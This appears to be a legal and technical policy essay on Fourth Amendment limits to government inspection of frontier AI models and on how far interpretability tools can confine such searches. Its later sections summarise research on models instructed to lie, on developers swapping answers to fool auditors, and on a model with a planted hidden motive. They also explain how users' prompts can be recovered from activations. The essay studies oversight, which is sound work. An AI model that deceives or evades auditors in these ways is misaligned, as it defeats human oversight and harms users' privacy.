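In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit heard that a tenant named Camara was living in the back of his ground-floor premises, which the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow. Inspectors visited three times without a warrant, and the city prosecuted Camara for refusing to let them in. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to insist on a warrant. Without one, an occupant could not tell whether the inspection was necessary, how far the inspector's powers went or whether anyone had authorised the visit, and could challenge the inspection only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

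The Court rejected Camara's other argument, that the city needed evidence that his own home broke the housing code. Faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, and the justices accepted that only routine inspection of every building would find it. A judge could therefore issue a warrant based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area. The justices expected inspectors to seek warrants mainly after someone refused them entry, and did not rule out inspections without a warrant in emergencies.

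On the same day, the Supreme Court's *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) extended the rule to businesses. Seattle had convicted See for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse. The justices reversed the conviction but did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale. A law that required tests before a model's release would therefore start from a stronger legal position than a power to enter at any time.

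Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in both cases, complained that the majority had invented a "newfangled" kind of warrant that judges would rubber-stamp. The Fourth Amendment's text gives him some support, since it forbids any warrant without probable cause and makes no exception for housing inspectors. The majority avoided this problem by redefining probable cause for inspections as a good public reason to inspect. A judge who only checks that a building is on the list adds little protection, though the list itself guards against inspections motivated by grudges, as random selection did in the California trial.

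### Mr Barlow asks for a warrant

In September 1975, an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the company had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, and because the inspector had none, refused to let him into the employees' area.

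In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute that let OSHA inspect almost any workplace in the country. The Court held, five to three, that this gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when, and it required a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wanted to carry out inspections. The owner would learn the "scope and objects of the search" from the warrant, and the inspector was not expected to go beyond them.

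In a footnote especially relevant to AI, the *Barlow's* majority wrote that it was particularly important to define an inspection's scope carefully when it covers documents. The majority rejected OSHA's claim that it could review, without a warrant, any records directly related to an inspection's purpose. But it did not settle how precise a warrant must be. The order that OSHA had obtained against Barlow covered all "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" bearing on workplace safety, and the justices left open whether such an order could serve as a warrant. Lower courts have since had to judge individual warrants. In a case involving Mosher Steel, described in a U.S. Department of Justice brief, a federal court in Texas upheld an OSHA warrant because its scope was properly limited and the agency had picked the company at random under a neutral programme.

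OSHA had warned that warrants would burden inspectors and courts, and that inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise. The majority replied that a judge could issue a warrant without telling the company. It expected most employers to keep consenting, though it admitted that its ruling might encourage refusals and that only later evidence would show how many.

Refusal rates in older city inspections varied widely. According to Clark's 1967 dissent, San Francisco inspectors met fewer than ten refusals in a year when they inspected more than 62,000 apartments, hotels and dwellings, but the law there required people to let inspectors in. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, people refused 2,540 of 16,171 requests, or about one in six. Neither figure measures how many employers demanded warrants after *Barlow's* or what those warrants cost.

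Frontier AI would place only a small burden on the courts. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. Even if ten developers each refused an inspection every month, judges would receive only 120 applications a year.

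### Closely regulated industries

The main exception is for "closely regulated" businesses, whose owners should expect inspections. The Supreme Court first applied it to liquor and guns, then to mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A federal inspector had gone to a Wisconsin quarry to check whether its owners had fixed 25 earlier safety violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, told him to get a warrant.

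Dewey lost because the mining statute already provided most of the protection a warrant would. It required at least two inspections a year of every surface mine and four of every underground mine, and federal rules set the standards inspectors would check. If an operator refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in. The government had to sue, and the operator could then ask the judge to protect its trade secrets.

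The justices rejected the quarry owners' argument that the exception covered only industries with a long history of regulation. Under that rule, they pointed out, new industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant, however dangerous they were and however carefully Congress wrote the rules. This reasoning is the best precedent for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry.

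In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions for the exception. According to LexPlug's case summary, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard in November 1982 under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. Burger could not show them a licence or the required record of his cars. The officers searched the yard and found stolen vehicles.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search. Under its test, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and inspections without warrants must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means it must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and limit the inspector's discretion over time, place and scope. Dismantling cars was a fairly new trade, but the Court treated it as a branch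 of the old junk business, which New York had regulated for many years. New York's highest court later rejected this exception to the warrant requirement under the state's own constitution, so a state AI inspector there might need a warrant where a federal one would not.

The exception has narrowed since. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could be jailed for up to six months (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*). In June 2015 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*) because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they had to comply.

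The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to meet hygiene standards, but so did many other businesses. She also wrote that hotels did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015). Rory Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, thought the ruling appeared to restrict the exception generally, and lower courts have sometimes read it that way. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court revived a suit by the owners of a Kansas dog-training kennel who objected to warrantless inspections.

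### Demands for records

Agencies usually get records by sending a written demand, called an administrative subpoena, rather than an inspector. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling on their prices, and two of them objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Supreme Court sided with the agency, holding that such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to investigate the matter, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency may make such a demand just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law, even if it doesn't suspect a violation.

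That test is loose, but it does require a scope. *See* describes a valid subpoena as "sufficiently limited in scope, relevant in purpose, and specific in directive". The agency must say which documents it wants, and the company can ask a court to review the demand before being penalised for refusing. Similarly, Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggested that Los Angeles could satisfy the *Patel* ruling by using something more like a subpoena when a hotel objected.

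An AI regulator would therefore have good reason to send a developer a written demand instead of inspecting its premises. A demand for the training reports on Larch 3, or for a copy of its weights, looks much like a demand for business records. A demand for access to the running model is less similar. If an agency wants to send Larch 3 queries for five weeks with the safety filters off, the developer has to provide a service, and most of the records the agency wants do not exist yet. A court might still apply the *Morton Salt* test, since nobody enters the building, or it might treat the testing as an inspection. Under either approach, a demand for whatever the agency may later think of would probably be too indefinite.

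| Basis for access | Who or what sets the limits | Can the company object first? |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant under a neutral plan | A judge, in the warrant | Not if the judge issues it without notice |
| Close regulation | The statute and regulations | Not necessarily |
| Administrative subpoena | The agency, in its demand | Yes |
| Consent | The company, in its agreement | Yes, by refusing |

None of these routes requires the full terms of a scoped authorisation, but an agency that included them could more easily persuade a court that its inspection was reasonable.

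### When a private tester counts as the government

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a search that a private person makes on their own initiative, however intrusive. The difficult cases involve private bodies acting under a statute. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents. The rules also allowed, but did not require, tests after some lesser incidents and breaches of safety rules. The government argued that the optional tests were private because the railways were private companies and could choose not to test.

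The Supreme Court disagreed. The regulations overrode state laws and union agreements that might have prevented testing, and they barred railways from bargaining away the power to test. They also gave the government a right to some of the results. Crew members who refused a test had to stop doing safety-related work. The justices said that whether the amendment applied depended on the degree of government participation in all the circumstances, and here it was high enough. They then upheld testing without warrants or suspicion, partly because the regulations narrowly defined when a railway could test someone.

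The federal appeals court in Denver went further in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's software had flagged one image attached to an email as child abuse material. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit with special duties and powers under federal law, and an analyst there opened the email and three other attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that the centre was either a government entity or the government's agent. However, courts have generally treated an internet company's own scanning as private, even though the law requires the company to report what it finds. A legal duty to report does not by itself make a private monitor a government agent.

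### An unannounced demand for the weights

If federal inspectors demanded a copy of Larch 3's weights from its developer, they would first need a statute that allows it. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no law that would clearly let the president force developers to submit models for vetting. The most plausible candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry, including by inspecting companies' "books, records and properties". But the Act's purpose is to ensure the country can produce what it needs for defence, and they concluded that compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly into any of its powers.

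Congress could provide the authority, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. A court would very probably hold that the Fourth Amendment protects model weights. Nothing like them existed in 1791, but they are files that a company keeps on private servers and guards as trade secrets, and the Amendment already protects a hotel's guest register.

Inspectors might argue that frontier AI is closely regulated. The danger could well be serious enough, and *Dewey* allows new industries to qualify. But the United States has no federal inspection scheme for AI like the one for mines. States impose a few duties to report and arrange audits, but these are closer to the general rules that did not make hotels closely regulated. A new statute could change this if it set the frequency, subject and limits of inspections in detail, but a bare power to demand weights at any time would fail *Burger*'s third condition.

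Without that exception, the company must have a chance to challenge the demand before it faces a penalty. A rule that fined it from noon without allowing earlier review would have the same fault as the Los Angeles ordinance. Under current law, the demand would therefore probably be unconstitutional even if Congress had authorised it in general terms.

The agency could still surprise the company by getting a warrant in advance, as the *Barlow's* majority suggested. To get one, it might show the judge a plan to examine one randomly chosen model from each large developer every year. If a model were attacking other companies' computers, the inspectors could rely on the emergency exception instead, though the exception would more easily justify stopping the attack than taking a permanent copy of the weights.

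A warrant for "the weights of Larch 3" would also easily satisfy the particularity clause, because it would name one identifiable set of files. It would not by itself limit which of the model's abilities the agency could test.

### A licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire the inspector, and the bill gives officials no power to enter the developer's premises themselves. The inspection may look like the annual audit that listed companies must hire private accountants to carry out, which few people would call a government search.

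But the government would be more closely involved than in an ordinary audit. The assessor needs a federal licence and, under the U.S. House of Representatives text, must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The department and the Attorney General can also obtain the unredacted report and "supporting materials" on request. In *Skinner*, the railways could choose whether to carry out the optional tests, whereas here the assessment is compulsory. A court could well decide that the assessor is acting for the government.

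The best counterargument is that the developer chooses the assessor, and the assessor decides how often to report beyond the legal minimum. The bill's separate annual audit also covers smaller frontier developers. It looks more private because officials get only a redacted copy of the auditor's report on request.

The developer's signature on the assessor's contract would not establish meaningful consent to a search, because the developer would have to sign to avoid a fine. In *Barlow's*, the majority refused to treat running an ordinary business as consent to later searches.

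If the assessor does count as the government, the bill still has a reasonable chance of surviving. The words "reasonably necessary" give a court a standard for judging requests. The Commerce Department can order extra assessments for three reasons: to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk. A developer that refuses a request pays nothing unless the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted into the scheme, sues.

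If a developer challenged a request and a court took 60 days to uphold it, the developer could owe up to $60 million in fines. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court has objected to penalties so heavy that nobody dares to challenge a law in court. Congress could fix this problem by suspending the fine while a court considers a prompt objection made in good faith.

The right to supporting materials is harder to defend. The bill does not require officials to give a reason or name the documents they want, and an assessor's files might include transcripts, activations and internal emails. If a court treated the assessor as private, officials could rely on *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), which lets them look again at what a private searcher has already seen and passed on. But *Jacobsen* involved a package that delivery company employees had opened on their own initiative. A legal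 duty to hand over the files looks more like a subpoena, so the safest reading would require officials to identify the materials in each request and let the company object. Users' rights in any conversations among those materials are a separate matter.

### A voluntary evaluator

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. The Fourth Amendment allows their agreement to cover everything the company owns without naming a purpose. They remain private evaluators even if they report something alarming to the government. That would change if, for example, the FBI asked them to search Anthropic's logs for a particular user, because they would then be searching on the government's behalf.

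US CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the Fourth Amendment applies to its tests, but it doesn't need a warrant for what a company consents to. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a car-search case, the Supreme Court said that the stated object of a search generally defines the scope of consent. If a developer lets US CAISI test a model's hacking skills, the agency cannot treat that as permission to read the company's board minutes. A clear written purpose helps both sides, because a vague agreement leaves a court to decide what the company reasonably thought it was allowing.

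Ball and Frazier favour this approach, with a fixed window for US CAISI to test a model two or three weeks before release. They think developers would agree because they would otherwise face a compulsory scheme or blame for an attack they could have prevented. Those pressures would not normally invalidate consent, because companies often cooperate with regulators to avoid stricter laws.

A direct threat, by contrast, may invalidate consent. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers into her house after they said they had a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that she had not consented. The same objection would apply if an official falsely told a developer that the law required it to hand over its weights. The case is harder if the official threatens to use a real but loosely defined power, such as the one behind the Fable 5 order, unless the developer opens its models to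 inspection. A court would have to decide whether the developer had made a bargain or been coerced.

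## Can a search of a model be confined?

A warrant for the weights of Larch 3 would confine inspectors far less than a warrant for a house confines the police. Officers looking for a stolen television can't search the medicine cabinet, because no television would fit inside. Granick notes in *Making Warrants Great Again* (2026) that computers have no such physical limits, since one drive stores private papers of every kind together. Those papers are still separate files, but no part of Larch 3 holds only its knowledge of medicine or only its knowledge of hacking.

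### Why a model has no rooms

A "feature" is a property that a model's activations record, such as "this text is about medicine". It is usually stored as a distributed representation, meaning a pattern across thousands of numbers that each contribute to many other features. Models also seem to record more features than they have numbers, which forces the patterns to overlap, an effect researchers call superposition.

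A toy model with only two numbers in each activation shows the effect. Suppose the activation has to represent three features: medicine, hacking and cookery. They are best separated by giving them directions 120 degrees apart on a flat sheet. Medicine is (1, 0), hacking is (−0.5, 0.87) and cookery is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, an inspector multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If a text is only about hacking, its activation is (−0.5, 0.87), so the reading for medicine is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87, or −0.5, rather than zero, even though the text contains nothing medical.

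| Active features | Activation | Reading for medicine | Reading for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hacking | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Medicine at half strength | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Medicine and hacking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

An inspector could ignore negative readings, which works as long as only one feature is active. This approach fails for a question about hacking an insulin pump, which involves both medicine and hacking. The medicine reading is 0.5, the same as for a text that mentions medicine in passing, and only the hacking reading distinguishes the two cases. An inspector authorised to look only for medicine would therefore also have to look for hacking to understand the result.

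Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so any two features can overlap much less, perhaps by 0.05 instead of 0.5. But many features are active at once. If a hundred others each add or subtract 0.05 at random, the typical combined error is about 0.5 again.

A probe can learn to correct for these overlaps only if they appear in its training examples. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this on artificial data with more features than dimensions, leaving certain combinations of features out of the training set. Simple probes failed on the missing combinations. A probe trained to detect false medical reassurance might likewise work well on ordinary patients' questions but misread one from a nurse writing a crime novel.

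### Tools for separating features

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to separate overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It is trained to keep the sum close to the original activation while using few entries. If each entry matched a single, complete concept, an authorisation could list the entries an inspector may read, much as a warrant lists rooms.

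The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary often don't match concepts one to one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes three common faults. As the dictionary grows, one concept may split into many narrow entries, so "medicine" becomes dozens of entries for particular drugs and complaints. A narrow entry may also absorb part of a broader one. For example, an entry for painkillers might respond to aspirin and paracetamol but not to ibuprofen, because ibuprofen has its own entry. And when two concepts often occur together, the dictionary may merge them into one entry.

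Dictionary entries can suggest where to look, but these faults make them too unreliable to serve as the legal boundaries of a search. An inspector limited to "painkillers" could miss the ibuprofen question, while a merged entry for illness and anxiety would reveal something about the user's mood that nobody had authorised the inspector to see. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still lists absorption and entries with several meanings among the gaps in this research. Its experiments used models of up to 4 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models.

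Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

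An activation oracle accepts any question, which makes it hard to confine. An inspector authorised to ask "Does the model know this answer is false?" can also ask "Is the user a woman?" Karvonen and colleagues tested nearly the second question on models that adapted their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. With its best training settings, one version of the oracle identified the gender correctly 91 percent of the time.

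The oracles also make frequent mistakes and rarely express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training, but their oracles still often invented details. Asking the same question several times helps. In one secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but fewer than a fifth of cases had such an answer.

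A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being given a question to answer. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, whatever they are about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the context suggests it. They used the tool to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating one user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. In tracing the fault, they also saw a guess about the user's background that the user had never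 seen.

This tool is useful enough that inspectors will want it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model with an implanted motive. Auditors with the tool uncovered the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, while auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. But the tool's descriptions contain many false details, so an inspector's notes could attribute to a user a question they never asked. It also writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation, which makes it too expensive to run over everything and limits how widely inspectors can search with it, at least until the price falls.

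### Recovering what users typed

Activation oracles are trained partly to predict the words just before or after the point where an activation was recorded. Bauer and colleagues warn that an oracle may therefore answer a question from the text it reconstructs, not from information about how the model reacted to that text. This makes the oracles hard to evaluate and also suggests that activations contain much of what the user typed.

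In principle, a model's activations contain all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for the standard design of language model, two different prompts almost certainly never produce the same activations, a property mathematicians call injectivity.

The proof concerns the distance between the activations that two different prompts produce at the last word. This distance changes very smoothly as the weights change. A function this smooth is either zero for every set of weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin slice of them, just as a line drawn on paper covers no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing on the slice,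 and ordinary training steps don't move the weights onto it. The researchers also compared 100,000 real prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two that matched.

Their recovery method, SIPIT, works because these models read from left to right, so the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. If the prompt was "Can I take ibuprofen", the software runs the model on possible first words until "Can" reproduces the first recorded activation. It then tries "Can a", "Can he" and "Can I", and continues to the end of the prompt. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs at most a million trials, because each match identifies one token. SIPIT tries likely candidates first, so it usually needs far fewer. On GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, it recovered all 100 test prompts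 exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different method on GPT-2. The method recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent with a longer and wider search. Most of its errors involved common function words, while it recovered content words almost perfectly. Such errors do little to protect a patient's privacy, because a message that has lost "with" and "my" but kept "ibuprofen" and "blood pressure" still reveals medical information. The software could also detect its own mistakes without access to the original text.

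Both methods need the activations at every position in at least one layer and the ability to run the model. Nobody has yet shown an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last position alone, although the proof implies that that position contains the information. The tests also used short prompts and models far smaller than Larch 3 would be. But an inspector with white-box access would have everything the methods require, so relying on size alone for protection would be unwise.

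A permission therefore contradicts itself if it bars an inspector from reading users' conversations but allows access to the activations those conversations produced. The Larch 3 authorisation avoids this problem because it covers only activations from the evaluator's own queries.

### What a copy of the weights allows

An inspector who copies a model's weights can keep generating new material by querying the copy, whereas police who copy a hard drive get a fixed collection of files. The inspector can also retrain the copy to remove its refusals, or try to extract personal details it memorised from its training data.

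The Larch 3 authorisation allows 12,000 queries. If the evaluator held its own copy of the model, running at 100 queries a second, it would use up that allowance in two minutes. It could run more than 8 million queries in a day, and nobody else could count them. The evaluator could promise to delete the copy on the last day, but nobody could prove that it had kept no other copies.

An authorisation that limits only which weights the inspector may hold is therefore weak protection. Stronger protection requires limits on which programs the inspector may run on them, with which inputs, and which results may leave the computer. These limits work only if someone other than the inspector controls the computer. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would hold the weights itself, so any limit on their use would depend mainly on the department's restraint.

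### What courts require of a computer search

Police have much the same advantage when they copy a whole device to search later. Granick accepts that taking too much is often reasonable, since officers could otherwise have to spend weeks in someone's home. But she argues that the later search must be narrow, and she wants courts to require search protocols and logs of every query. Sometimes police can sort the material before they take it. In a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Green*, officers used a forensic tool at the scene to find which devices contained a particular file-sharing program, and took only those.

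The Tenth Circuit's *Armendariz v. City of Colorado Springs* (2026) shows how a digital search can be too broad even when the warrant lists search terms. In July 2021, Jacqueline Armendariz joined a march for housing rights. She says she dropped her bicycle in front of a running police officer, while the police say she threw it at him. He dodged it. Police took three phones, two computers and a hard drive from her home, then obtained a second warrant to search them. That warrant let them seize anything, from any date, that contained one of 26 words, including "bike", "officer", "housing" and "right".

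The judges found three main faults in this list. The words were not necessarily connected to the alleged assault. For example, "right" could match messages in which Armendariz was simply agreeing with somebody. The police knew exactly when the incident had happened and could have used the date to narrow the search. The warrant also let them keep every match, when they should have searched the matches and kept only evidence of the assault.

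Another part of the warrant covered two months of photos, messages and location data "determined to be relevant to this investigation". The judges thought this was too broad as well. The supporting statement discussed Armendariz's politics and a local activist group, so "this investigation" might have meant an inquiry into the whole march.

The court was deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it assumed that Armendariz's account of the facts was true. It refused the officers immunity at this stage. According to the ACLU of Colorado, which represents her, the court declined on 25 August 2026 to rehear the case before all its judges, and the suit will continue in the lower court.

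Concepts in a model could be as overbroad as the words on the Colorado list. A permission to examine "features related to deception" might cover every conversation in which a model summarised a detective story. A permission to find out whether Larch 3 gave medical advice that its activations represented as false would be much narrower. The court's distinction between searching and seizing is also useful, because software could process a large body of activations and give the inspector only the results that answered the question.

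In a case about Facebook data, the Tenth Circuit accepted a request for the account holder's name and address. But it rejected a demand for all of an activist group's posts and chats from one week, partly because Facebook already sorts its users' data and can supply a narrower selection. An AI developer can normally filter its usage logs by date or account, so an inspector would have little excuse for demanding all of them, but the developer can't divide a model's weights in this way.

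The judges confirmed that a warrant must describe what police are looking for but "need not include a particularized computer search strategy". This rule suits computers because the files exist before the search, and the method affects only which ones police find. With a model, the method partly creates the evidence, since ordinary queries, retraining and an activation oracle would each produce different material from the same weights. An authorisation to inspect a model should therefore name the methods to be used.

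### Limits on what inspectors do

An authorisation can limit an inspection by its question, method, layer, number of queries and time. Each of these limits leaves something open:

| Limit | What it restricts | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The subject of the inspection | Queries that serve two purposes, such as finding a security flaw that the inspector could either report or exploit |
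| Method | The programs an inspector may run | Wide searches with a general tool, such as an activation oracle |
| Layer | The activations an inspector may read | Recovery of a whole prompt from one permitted layer |
| Query count | The amount of testing | Long queries that each ask fifty things, and repeated analysis of saved results |
| Time | The dates of access | Later use of whatever the inspector copied or remembers |

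A limit on layers is the most misleading of the five because it looks most like a limit on rooms but does little for confidentiality. Focusing on certain layers may still help an audit. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the activations at any single layer preserve the full prompt, and recovering a prompt from the last layer took only slightly longer than from the first.

Limiting the method confines a search more effectively, especially if the method has a narrow output. A probe that returns one score per reply has to process the whole activation, but the inspector learns only the score. With an oracle, the inspector could get answers to many questions from the same activation. How much the software reports to the inspector therefore matters more than how much of the model it reads.

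These limits also need enforcement. With on-site access, inspectors work on the developer's computers, and the weights never leave. A daily cap on the data that inspectors can take away makes theft of the weights impractical. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so an inspector allowed to remove one gigabyte a day would need a thousand days to copy it. But the cap would do almost nothing to protect users. If one layer's activations take 16 kilobytes per token, the same gigabyte holds the activations for 62,500 tokens, or several hundred short conversations. On-site access also doesn't stop an inspector from asking about other subjects, and it may let the developer watch the tests and prepare for them.

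Query logs can show that an inspector went beyond the authorised search, but usually only afterwards and only if somebody checks them. Checking the log of a 12,000-query audit by hand would take a person weeks, although software could pick out the most unusual entries. A log also records what the inspector asked but not why, and it can't record what the inspector does with activations once they have left the developer's system.

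Secure hardware can prevent some misuse before it happens. Certain chips keep a program and its data encrypted while the program runs, then sign a statement identifying the program. The developer and the inspector could approve a program together, and each could check the statement. The inspector would never see the weights, and the developer wouldn't see the test questions, which would ease the dispute over logging under the EU's rules. But the signature proves only that the approved program ran. If they approved a program that wasn't narrow, such as an activation oracle, the chip would still run it. Researchers have also broken the protections on several such chips, particularly when they had physical access to the machine. And each unexpected question would need another approved program, which would bring back the delays that supporters of standing access complain about.

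Even a program that reports only totals can reveal too much if an inspector can request enough of them. Suppose it runs a probe over 200,000 conversations about medicines and reports only how many contained false reassurance. If it reports 4,212 for all the users and 4,211 for everyone except the man who asked about ibuprofen, the inspector can tell that one of the man's conversations was counted. The program could prevent this by rejecting counts for groups that differ by only a few people, or by adding a small random error to each total. It would also need a limit on the number of counts, because an inspector who could repeat the same count indefinitely could average the errors away.

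## What do inspectors miss when access is narrow?

An inspector who sees only a model's answers can count the wrong ones, but may not be able to tell a mistake from a lie. How much an inspector misses under a narrow permission therefore depends on what they are trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt so far to measure this.

The researchers varied three resources that an auditor might lack: access (how many of the model's layers the auditor could see), data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power (the size of the auditor's probe). For each combination, they trained probes and tested them on unseen cases, repeating this 64 times with different random choices. They then drew curves joining the combinations that did equally well. If one curve joins "many layers, few queries" to "few layers, many queries", the auditor can trade one for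 the other, so a developer unwilling to reveal activations could offer more queries instead. Each score is a minimum for what an auditor could achieve, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

### Unequal treatment

The first task was to measure how much a classifier, a small model that outputs yes or no, favours one of two groups. If it outputs yes for 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, its fairness gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for it. Their probes had to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries.

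Seeing more of the model cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and once the probes were fairly large, extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10.

This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and the auditor already has those answers. The main obstacle is chance. If half of each group gets a yes, an auditor who compares 50 men with 50 women will typically misestimate the gap by about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 of each, the typical error falls to about 1 point. Limiting the auditor to 100 queries would therefore harm this kind of audit far more than withholding the weights.

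### Swapped answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues used another 1,500 small classifiers and made the cheating hard to spot. For each query, they found the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence and passed off its response as the real one.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false response than to a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

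Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answer scored 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the probes' average by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, but it includes probes trained on a single query per model.

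Output-only access is therefore a poor choice when the inspector doubts the developer's honesty. But if the inspector controls the computer, or has proof of which program it ran, the developer has fewer chances to swap answers, so the inspector has less need to detect swaps.

### Lies

The third task was the lie detection described earlier. The four language models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 24 to 72 billion weights each. Each model received hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes had no access to the instructions.

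Giving the probes access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra transcripts helped most when the probes had access to no hidden layers, but they didn't fully make up for the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

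Judging by these figures, an authorisation for lie detection could probably name one late layer with little loss in performance. That rule would not suit every model, since probes for Mistral, the smallest of the four, kept improving when given deeper layers. With enough transcripts, the probes could work without hidden layers, scoring from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma on the reply text alone.

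The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. On these lies, the probes did best with word probabilities alone and slightly worse with access to hidden layers. Training on more transcripts of the original lies also tended to make probes with access to hidden layers worse at detecting new kinds.

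This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise a model under orders to lie. Nobody ordered the chatbot in the ibuprofen case to reassure its user, so a probe trained on lies told under orders might miss the chatbot's false answer even with access to every layer. An inspector with that probe would gain more from examples of false reassurance than from a wider permission.

### A planted motive

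The researchers used these probes to look for faults they had defined beforehand. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more open-ended inspection, which they called an auditing game. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to work out what it was.

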